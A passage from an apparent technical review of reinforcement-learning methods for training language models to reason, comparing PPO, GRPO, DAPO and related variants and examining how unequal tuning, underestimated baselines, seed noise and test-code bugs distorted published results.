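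A team that kept the default would have reported that GRPO clearly beat PPO. Most of the gap would have come from putting less effort into PPO, and one more run would have been enough to show this.

Even with $\lambda=1$, GRPO probably got more effort than PPO, because it is DeepSeek's own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, lists one researcher who proposed GRPO and wrote the first version, two others who refined it, and a fourth who improved its results with a large clipping range. For PPO, the supplement mentions only the tuning of $\lambda$. A better critic might have closed the remaining gap or put PPO ahead.

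DeepSeek concludes that PPO can come close to GRPO, but that GRPO suits large models and limited resources better because tuning PPO takes compute and its critic takes memory. The memory argument is sound, as it was for RLOO. The tuning argument is weaker now that anyone can copy $\lambda=1$, which Ahmadian and colleagues also found best for dialogue. It would be somewhat stronger if the best $\lambda$ varied between setups.

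### Why 0.95 fails on long answers

Suppose the critic has learned nothing and makes the same prediction $v$ at every point in a response. A reward $r$ arrives at the end, and there is no KL penalty. Every prediction error $\delta_t$ is then zero except the last, which is $r-v$. A token $k$ steps before the end gets the advantage

$$\hat A=\lambda^k\,(r-v)$$

The table shows the weight $\lambda^k$.

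| Tokens before the end | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |

With $\lambda=0.95$, the last 60 tokens hold 95% of the total weight. In a long solution these tokens mostly state the answer, so the reasoning that produced it gets almost no credit or blame.

An accurate critic would solve this problem, because its prediction would change after a useful step or a mistake, and nearby tokens would receive that change at nearly full weight. With $\lambda=0.95$, the training of early tokens therefore depends on the critic.

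A low $\lambda$ also slows the critic's learning. Standard PPO trains the critic towards the sum of its own prediction and the advantage, so the final reward takes longer to affect its predictions at early tokens. If the critic learned every position separately and matched its targets exactly, each round of training with $\lambda=0.95$ would carry the reward about $1/(1-\lambda)=20$ tokens further back, and covering 1,000 tokens would take roughly 50 rounds. Real critics share weights between positions and should learn faster, but setting $\lambda=1$ removes the delay because the target is then the final reward.

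The default of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. In a mathematics problem, the only reward comes at the end.

The KL penalty is another PPO setting whose effect grows with response length. Suppose the log-ratio between policy and reference model averages 0.05 per token and $\beta=0.01$. The total penalty is then 0.05 for a 100-token response and 2.5 for a 5,000-token response, more than the 1 point awarded for a correct answer. GRPO's usual loss averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, so long responses aren't penalized more. DeepSeek's team suggests that PPO's version may stop responses from getting longer, which would be a serious handicap for a model that needs to reason at length.

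### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, investigated why PPO failed on long chains of reasoning. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 32B and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year. The model first learned a reasoning format from a few dozen examples. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty.

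With $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic copied from a reward model, PPO's responses became much shorter early in training, and the model ended with an AIME accuracy of 5.6%.

Copying the critic from a reward model biased its first predictions here, although the copying is meant to make them sensible. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. When it serves as a critic, its prediction therefore rises as the response gets longer, even if the reasoning is poor. If the prediction rises by $c$ with every token, those rises add up to an advantage of nearly $20c$ for a token far from the end, compared with about $c$ for one near the end, so early tokens are favored simply for their position. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this bias.

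They made two fixes to PPO and named the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). First, they trained the critic before the policy, using responses sampled from the frozen policy and their final rewards, until the critic's error was low. Second, they set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. The results below are for a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

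| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual critic and $\lambda=0.95$ | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Repaired critic, policy $\lambda=0.9$ | 34.3% |
| Repaired critic, policy $\lambda=0.95$ | 41.3% |
| Repaired critic, policy $\lambda=0.99$ | 41.9% |
| Repaired critic, policy $\lambda=1$ | 29.4% |

GRPO leads ordinary PPO by 30.2 points but trails the best repaired version of PPO by 6.1, so repairing PPO alone was enough to reverse the ranking.

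A policy $\lambda$ of 1 scored about 12 points lower than 0.95, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's result. But ordinary PPO uses the same $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic, so DeepSeek's change to 1 probably improved the critic's targets as well as the policy's advantages. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the critic's $\lambda$ was already 1 in all four repaired runs. Both results fit the idea that the critic needs $\lambda=1$, while the policy can use a lower value once the critic is good enough. The lower value reduces noise, so a longer run or a larger batch might shrink the 12-point gap.

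The length of the critic's pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspects that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. Someone who knew to pretrain the critic but stopped at 50 steps would have lost almost 10 points of accuracy.

The paper's introduction gives the overall gain as 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first score comes from runs with a context limit of 8,000 tokens and the second from a run with 16,000. At the shorter limit, the score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. That is still a very large improvement, but some of the reported gain comes from giving the model more room to reason.

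### How strong the GRPO baseline was

Yuan and colleagues also compared VC-PPO with GRPO at the 16,000-token limit. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a site for programming competitions.

| Test | GRPO | VC-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, average accuracy | 38.9% | 48.8% |
| AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPQA | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Codeforces | 12.6% | 12.8% |

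The 9.9-point lead on AIME amounts to about three of the 30 problems. In 32 attempts, VC-PPO solved 22 problems at least once and GRPO solved 21, so VC-PPO led mainly because it solved problems more reliably, not because it could solve more of them. Neither method clearly leads on the other two tests, though most of the training data was mathematical.

GRPO's score of 38.9% is also suspiciously low. DeepSeek had already reported 47.0% for a model it trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base. VC-PPO would lead that score by 1.8 points, or about half a problem.

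Yuan and colleagues caution that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek has not released its training data. DeepSeek may also have trained for longer. The 8-point shortfall could therefore come from the data, the training length or badly chosen GRPO settings. Yuan and colleagues tried four values of the policy's $\lambda$ and three lengths of critic pretraining, but their paper describes no similar search for GRPO. They also ran these trials on AIME itself, so the best settings may have scored well partly by chance on those 30 problems.

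This experiment is thus strong evidence that poor critic training made PPO look bad, but much weaker evidence that PPO beats GRPO, because the favoured method, this time PPO, again seems to have received more tuning.

### What the later systems changed

Several teams trained the same Qwen base model in early 2025. Each system combined a different set of changes to ordinary PPO or GRPO, and the table shows how many.

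| System | Uses a critic | Changes | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B model | No | Not counted | 47.0% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 2 | 48.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes | 2 | Above 47.0% |
| DAPO | No | At least 4 | About 50% |
| VAPO | Yes | 7 | 60.4% |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes the simplest of the PPO systems, which uses ordinary PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty. Its team reports higher scores than DeepSeek's 32B model on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 (a set of competition problems) after a tenth of the training steps. This is good evidence that PPO can compete with GRPO without elaborate changes. It also makes the 29.4% that Yuan and colleagues got with a policy $\lambda$ of 1 harder to interpret, because the same value worked well here. Differences in data, batch size, training length or context limit could explain the different results.

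DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a modified GRPO, also from ByteDance. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* lists the main modifications:

- It weights all tokens in a batch equally, whereas GRPO gives a token in a 10,000-token response a hundredth of the weight of one in a 100-token response.
- It raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining from an update once it reaches 1.2%, so rare but useful tokens spread slowly.
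- It drops the KL penalty.
- It samples more when all the responses to a prompt are correct or all are wrong, since such a group gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

*VAPO* (2025) went back to the critic. It took the first two of these changes from DAPO, critic pretraining and separate values of $\lambda$ from VC-PPO, and several responses per prompt from GRPO. It also added a loss that imitates correct responses. The seventh change was a policy $\lambda$ that depends on the length $l$ of the response:

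$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant the team chooses. If $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a 1,000-token response has $\lambda=0.998$ and a 10,000-token response has $\lambda=0.9998$. With an uninformative critic, the final reward would reach the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}=0.14$ in both cases. A token's distance from the end now matters only as a fraction of the response's length, so one $\alpha$ can serve short and long answers.

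VAPO leads DAPO by about 10 points, and *VAPO* presents this as evidence that methods with a critic have a higher ceiling. Both systems weight tokens equally, raise the clipping limit and sample several responses per prompt. But VAPO also has its three changes to the critic and $\lambda$, plus the imitation loss, while DAPO has its extra sampling, so the lead reflects at least five differences. The imitation loss needs no critic and could be added to DAPO. Removing parts of VAPO one at a time can show that VAPO depends on them, but not how DAPO would perform with the same imitation loss.

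The critic-free side is less likely to have been neglected here than in most comparisons. VC-PPO shares four of its five authors with DAPO, and one of them is the corresponding author for VAPO, so they had good reason to make both kinds of method work. VAPO still had an advantage from coming last, since its developers could keep whatever had worked in the earlier systems.

The scores in the table don't separate systems with a critic from those without one. DAPO scores between two PPO systems, and the system with the most changes scores highest. The base model can matter more than all of these differences. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an AIME accuracy of 77.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with 671 billion parameters. That is 31 points above its 32B model, a gap three times VAPO's lead over DAPO.

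### Whether a critic can follow long reasoning

DeepSeek's team doubts that critics suit long reasoning. A reasoning model often changes its approach partway through a response, so the longer the response, the less its beginning may reveal about whether the final answer will be correct. The argument is plausible, but the supplement includes no measurement of how accurate a critic's predictions are.

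It also overstates the critic's task in PPO, which is only to predict the average reward from a given point in the response. If the first 500 tokens contain no information about the outcome, the right prediction is the policy's average reward on that problem, which GRPO also estimates from its group of responses. A well-trained critic would start from the same number and improve on it wherever the partial response contained useful information. However, it is difficult to train such a critic from one reward per response.

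Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that critics can learn something useful about long reasoning. With a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95, a token 1,000 steps from the end receives practically nothing directly from the final reward, so nearly all its useful training signal has to come through the critic. If the critic's predictions had been worthless, that run should have done badly, but it scored 41.3%, above both GRPO and the version with $\lambda=1$. This evidence is indirect and comes from one model and 30 problems.

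The same experiments also support DeepSeek's practical concern. The team had to change how the critic started, what it trained on and how long it trained before it became useful, while GRPO reached 35.8% without any of that work.

### Two later comparisons that disagree

The large systems changed too many things at once to isolate the algorithm. Two smaller studies held more of the setup fixed.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (December 2025), Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with each algorithm on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Lian then tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) and academic questions (MMLU-Pro).

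| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without extra sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO differ by at most 1.1 points, and PPO is ahead on MATH. The largest difference between trained models is on GSM8K, where DAPO leads PPO by 3 points and GRPO by 2.5. Lian switched off DAPO's extra sampling because it added more than 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy. Without it, DAPO is GRPO with different token weights, a higher clipping limit and no KL penalty, so the gap between DAPO and GRPO is between two settings of nearly the same algorithm. On every test where GRPO beats PPO, except BBH, DAPO leads GRPO by more than GRPO leads PPO.

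Lian tried several learning rates and an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices varied) for PPO, and several group sizes and KL coefficients for GRPO. The paper doesn't give PPO's $\lambda$, so PPO might have tied with GRPO despite a handicap of the kind DeepSeek found. The experiment also tests transfer from one arithmetic game, using a small model. Longer training on harder mathematics could give a different ranking.

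In the other study, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. This is a different team from the one that reimplemented PPO in 2024. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly. GRPO training frequently collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE remained stable. The table gives average scores over seven sets of questions.

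| Model | REINFORCE | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.7% | 42.2% | 43.3% |

The 7B averages contain a mistake that affects the ranking. For REINFORCE and GRPO, the team averaged the scores within two groups of datasets and then averaged the two results. For PPO, they averaged all seven datasets directly, which gives a lower number because the harder group has more datasets. Using either method for all three algorithms removes nearly all the difference in their averages.

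| How the 7B scores are averaged | REINFORCE | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 43.7% | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Over the seven datasets | 42.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Over the two groups | 43.7% | 43.4% | 43.4% |

REINFORCE's lead over PPO falls from 1.5 points to 0.3. By comparison, changing the prompt template raised the 7B model's score with PPO by 1.9 points. The 7B results therefore give no good reason to prefer either algorithm on accuracy, although REINFORCE used fewer searches per question, averaging 1.35 to PPO's 1.97.

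REINFORCE's lead on the 3B model is more convincing. It beats PPO on all seven datasets, by an average of 3.1 points. (GRPO's average of 31.5% should be 32.0%, which still leaves it second.) But REINFORCE and GRPO trained on five responses per prompt, and PPO on one. If the batch size of 512 counts prompts, PPO trained on about 307,000 responses over 600 steps and the other two on about 1.5 million each.

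The tuning wasn't equal either. Xu and colleagues copied their PPO and GRPO settings from Search-R1, the system they were studying, and their REINFORCE settings from another project, ZeroSearch. Like Zhou and colleagues' run with tool-using models, a collapse with borrowed settings shows that GRPO can be fragile, but it doesn't show that GRPO would still collapse after tuning. Xu's team had also used PPO to choose the prompt template and compare reward functions, which might have favoured PPO slightly.

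Their explanation for GRPO's instability also conflicts with their setup. They argue that GRPO suffers from noise in the group average, which REINFORCE avoids by using the reward directly. But according to the paper's appendix, both methods estimated a reward baseline from the five responses to each prompt. If so, something else must have caused the collapse, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation or one of the borrowed settings.

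## Reasoning gains that shrank when the baseline was measured properly

Papers on reasoning often compare a trained model with the same model before training. This baseline needs no tuning or debugging, but its score still depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the program that extracts the answer. If those settings suit the trained model better, part of the reported gain comes from underestimating the baseline.

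In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued that most of seven widely discussed papers had reported baseline scores that were too low. For one popular model, the reported baseline was about 15 points too low.

### Seven papers and their starting scores

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, lists the seven papers and the suspected fault in each.

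- Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with random or wrong rewards. Their starting score was far below what others had measured for the same model.
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards a model for being confident. The untrained model often missed the required answer format, and with a more standard format it beat the trained one.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained on a single problem. The critique suspects a bad temperature and different test procedures for the two models.
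- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also uses the model's own certainty as the reward. The trained model did not beat the untrained one's official score, which Qwen's developers had measured with worked examples in the prompt.
- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* trains a model to make reference answers more probable. Its tests used a temperature of 0, which the model's documentation advises against.
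- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* trains a model to be more certain of its output. The suspected fault is again a very low temperature.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* treats the model's most common answer as correct. Its starting scores were also lower than other measurements.

Most of these faults are inferred from informed guesses, since the papers didn't always give their test settings. The low starting scores are easier to check. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had measured many models with one standard procedure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH500 there, compared with about 49% in *Spurious Rewards*. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 51.7%, compared with 36.0% in Wang and colleagues' paper.

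| Model and training signal | Reported gain on MATH500 | Gain over the remeasured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | +28.8 | about +14 |
| 7B, majority vote | +26.5 | about +11 |
| 7B, wrong labels | +24.6 | about +9 |
| 7B, random rewards | +21.4 | about +6 |
| 7B, reward for format only | +16.4 | about +1 |
| 1.5B, one training example | +37.6 | +21.9 |

The low baseline also makes random rewards seem more effective relative to correct ones. Random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct rewards over the reported baseline, but about 45% over the remeasured one. The two trained models are 7.4 points apart either way, but the low baseline raises the gain from correct rewards to 28.8 points, which makes that difference look small.

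Other fields have the same problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. Sixty of those papers under-reported the numerical methods' baseline.

### Whether the trained models were under-measured too

The last column of the table mixes two evaluations. Let $b$ and $t$ be a paper's scores before and after training, and $b'$ and $t'$ the scores under a better evaluation. The gain we want is $t'-b'$, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so only $t-b'$ is available:

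$$t'-b'=(t-b')+(t'-t)$$

If the better evaluation adds 15 points to both models, the reported gain was right all along.

Some evidence suggests that it would add much less to the trained ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500. Other teams had trained these models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues' model with correct rewards scored about 78%. The two evaluations therefore seem to agree on trained models but differ by 15 points on the untrained one, although this is a rough check because the training recipes differed. The pattern would make sense, because a model trained on checked answers learns to put its answer where the checking program looks for it.

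Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, also describes a "spurious" prompt that, without any training, raised the 7B model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is nearly as large as the reported gain from random rewards.

A revised abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* still reports the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, but adds that only 8.6 of those 37.6 points go beyond format correction. Across six mathematics tests, 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained go beyond format correction. Wang and colleagues measured this baseline by training with a reward for format alone.

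By subtraction, format correction alone brings the 1.5B model to 65.0%, 13 points above Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurement. Even the remeasured baseline may therefore understate what the untrained model could do.

The paper's main comparison doesn't depend on the starting score. Training on one example and training on about 1,200 both gave 73.6%. But if most of the improvement was in format, the tie is less surprising, since one example may be enough to teach a format.

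Shao and colleagues kept their claim in the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, which reports gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to a bias in GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out on average. But with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that already has a probability of 90% can't become 20% more likely, so the upper limit never stops an increase, while the lower limit stops decreases at 72%. As a result, the policy drifts towards what it already tended to do.

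Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw this drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO moved towards the choice that the starting policy favoured, and REINFORCE did not. Researchers disagree about whether the bias is large enough to matter in a real language model. If the gain is 6 points instead of 21, there is also less for the bias to explain.

### Seed noise on a 30-question test

Even a well-chosen test procedure gives noisy scores on a small test. Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 AIME questions, never solves 17, and solves each of the other 8 half the time. Its average accuracy is $9/30=30\%$. The standard deviation of a single run is

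$$\sqrt{8\times0.5\times0.5}=1.41\text{ questions, or }4.7\text{ points}$$

In a similar real case, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

If a team runs the invented model twice and labels the second run "trained", the second run wins by at least two questions (6.7 points) 23% of the time and by at least three questions (10 points) 10.5% of the time. If the team tests five identical checkpoints once each and reports the best, that score beats a single baseline run by 5.4 points on average. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.1 points.

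Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure can't be right if the questions are independent, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test is then at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. It is probably the difference between the best and worst seeds.

Other test settings mattered about as much:

- Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but less stable ones.
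- Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Seed noise alone would typically spread five ten-run averages over about 4 points, so the hardware and its software probably contributed.
- Switching between two evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% and moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%, although with three seeds the second result could be noise.
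- Short length limits cut off answers, and instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then used the same procedure to test published models before and after reinforcement learning, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500. The table gives the change in points for some of these models.

| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
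|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points originally reported for the Open-RS models disappeared. DeepScaleR's gains held up, as did those of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO with $\lambda=1$ and also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests.

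LIMR and Oat-Zero both improved a lot on AIME 2024 but hardly changed on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. It could happen if developers choose checkpoints and settings by their AIME 2024 scores.

Their verdict on the R1-Distill models is a little too harsh. Their headline chart places the reported improvements within the spread of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. Their standard deviations give a standard error of 2.3 for STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 and 2.0 for FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025, so each gain is more than twice its standard error. With this many models and tests, one or two such results could be luck, but the data don't justify dismissing them.

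Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds and reporting the standard deviation. Researchers should choose the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keep them fixed across tests. They should also allow enough room for long answers, use the right chat template, and check answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Releasing code, prompts and outputs would let others find mistakes.

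Choosing the temperature separately for each model gives the baseline the same tuning as the trained model. Like any tuning, this should be done on questions separate from those used for evaluation.

### Two techniques against GRPO and DAPO

Using the same test procedure doesn't settle which training method is better, because the training settings may still favour one of them. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in training as well by re-testing popular techniques in a single framework, Alibaba's ROLL, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

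The published advice was contradictory. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, REINFORCE++ does so across the batch, and a later variant of GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation altogether. Liu and colleagues got the best results from a mixture:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\text{group})}{\mathrm{std}(\text{batch})}$$

Suppose seven of eight responses to an easy problem are correct. GRPO gives the single failure an advantage of −2.65, while the mixture gives it −1.75 if the standard deviation across the batch is 0.5. The failure therefore has less influence on the update under the mixture.

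Other techniques helped some models but not others. Raising the upper clipping limit improved the instruction-tuned models but had little effect on base models, or made them worse. Weighting all tokens equally improved base models, while instruction-tuned models generally did better when every response had equal weight. Teams that started from different kinds of models could therefore have reached opposite conclusions without making any mistakes.

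Liu and colleagues then combined the mixed normalisation and equal token weights with a plain PPO loss. They call this Lite PPO, although it has no critic and so is closer to GRPO than to ordinary PPO. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the 4B model, the other two peaked and then collapsed.

GRPO and DAPO probably did not get as much tuning as Lite PPO. The paper lists one configuration, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and a single seed, and describes no separate search for either method. Lite PPO's two techniques had already performed best in experiments on the same base models and six tests. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapses.

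DAPO was also at a disadvantage because it uses the higher clipping limit, which its developers chose for a 32B model and which Liu and colleagues had just found unhelpful on base models. The comparison is decent evidence that DAPO's defaults don't suit these smaller models, but it can't show that Lite PPO would beat a version of DAPO tuned for them.

### Strong models as a rival explanation

Results can conflict even when they are measured properly. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) that the surprising methods work mainly when a model is already good at the task. They measure this ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B is strong at mathematics and weak at most logic puzzles, and Llama 3.1 8B is weak at both.

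They trained both models with several signals, mostly using DAPO. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and the scores are percentages.

| Training signal | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| Correct rewards, learning only from wrong answers | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 |
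| Random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 |

The results mostly fit their argument. For Qwen, learning only from wrong answers comes within 2.3 points of full training on mathematics but brings no gain on the puzzles. Llama is an exception, since the same method gives it most of the available gain on MATH500, where Llama is supposed to be weak.

But this study may also have measured its baseline too low. It reported 40.8% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.6%. Compared with 64.6%, correct rewards add 6.4 points, one example adds 0.6, and random rewards lower the score by 7.1. The two teams' starting scores match on AIME 2024 (3.3%) and nearly match on AMC 2023, another competition (31.0% and 30.0%), so the discrepancy is specific to MATH500. On AMC 2023, random rewards still added 14.7 points, or about six of the 40 questions.

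The comparisons between trained models are the better evidence for Wu and colleagues' view because they don't depend on the starting score. Several poor signals produced scores close to those from correct rewards on mathematics, but none of the poor signals in the table came within 30 points on SynLogic.

A third explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test questions during its initial training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. If Qwen had seen the problems before, random rewards could be bringing out solutions it had memorised.

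Wu and colleagues answer this with a set of puzzles called Operation, on which both models have a high pass@k. Neither model could complete any of the questions word for word, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%, so such gains don't require contamination.

Format problems could still explain the gains. A model that often formats its answer incorrectly will score low on single attempts but much higher on pass@k, as Qwen does on Operation. The models had also trained on other puzzles, so they had not practised these. Wu and colleagues gave no worked examples in their test prompts. Adding a few for the untrained Qwen would show how much of the 26-point gain requires training.

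## A 2026 comparison reversed by errors in its own test code

Most of the faults described so far were found when someone else repeated or rechecked a comparison. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026), a student at the University of Melbourne, reports four faults in his own work. He had developed a training method called SAN (self-anchored normalisation), which beat truncated importance sampling (TIS), a standard method for the same job, in two separate training programs. He then read his launch scripts and logs line by line and found that much of SAN's lead came from errors in the code around the methods. After he corrected them, the two methods tied in one program, and SAN kept a smaller lead in the other.

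### Stale samples, TIS and SAN

Training only on fresh responses, as PPO and the critic-free methods normally do, leaves expensive hardware idle, because a few long responses can hold up every update. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by running two copies of the model. The sampler keeps writing responses while the learner trains, and it gets the learner's new weights only occasionally, so its responses are stale, meaning they come from an older policy. *Part II* (2025), which presents an asynchronous system called ROLL Flash, warns that staleness can lower accuracy. The two copies can also compute different token probabilities even when they have the same weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that fast generation software and training software sometimes disagreed completely, with one giving a token a probability of 1 and the other giving it 0.

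Importance weights correct for this gap. A token that had probability $q$ under the sampler and has probability $\pi$ under the learner gets a weight of $\pi/q$. Suppose the sampler picks token A 80% of the time and token B 20%, while the learner would pick A 40% of the time and B 60%. The weights are 0.5 for A and 3 for B. Since $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ and $0.2\times3=0.6$, the weighted frequencies match the learner's probabilities.

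The drawback is that a token the sampler rarely picks can get an enormous weight and dominate an update. TIS therefore caps the weight:

$$w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_t)}{q(y_t)},\,C\right)$$

With $C=2$, which Pan used, token B counts for 0.4 instead of 0.6. *LlamaRL* (2025) explains that a higher cap gives less bias but more noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) names two large asynchronous systems that use TIS, so TIS is a serious baseline.

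SAN doesn't use the sampler's probabilities at all. It computes each token's surprisal under the learner, $\ell_t=-\log\pi(y_t)$, and compares it with the mean surprisal $\bar S$ of the response:

$$w_t=\min\!\left(1,\,\frac{\bar S}{\ell_t}\right)$$

Suppose a response has four tokens with surprisals of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 3.0. The learner gives the last token a probability of 5%. The mean surprisal is 1.0, so the first three tokens get full weight and the last gets a third. SAN then divides by the weighted total of the surprisals, which is 2.0. Two variants, SAN+ and SANref, also use surprisals from a frozen reference model.

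### The first results

Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K in both programs. One was verl, an open-source library, where the sampler got new weights every 64 or 96 updates. The runs usually lasted 100 updates, so with the 96-update interval almost all the training data came from the initial model. The other program ran on a single GPU and trained on responses generated 32 updates earlier.

SAN or one of its variants finished ahead in every setting. On verl with a refresh interval of 64, all nine runs from the SAN family beat all six baseline runs. If the labels were unrelated to the scores, the probability of this split would be 1 in 5,005. At an interval of 96, the PPO baseline ended between 10% and 28% accuracy and SAN+ between 75% and 77%. In the single-GPU trainer, TIS's reward collapsed to almost zero.

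The collapse even had an explanation. The trainer's diagnostics showed that many of the TIS weights shrank towards zero, and then the gradients grew sharply.

### A clip that never acted

In Pan's verl runs, the learner recomputed the "old" policy's probabilities for PPO's clipped ratio at the start of every update. It took only one gradient step per batch, so the old and current policies were identical at that step. The ratio was therefore exactly 1 for every token, and clipping had no effect.

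The logged fraction of clipped tokens was zero on every update in all 21 baseline runs with a lagging sampler. This fraction can be zero when the policy changes slowly, but at an interval of 96, the KL divergence between sampler and learner reached 7 to 9 nats per token. At that divergence, a sampled token was, on a geometric average, at least 1,000 times less likely under the learner than under the sampler.

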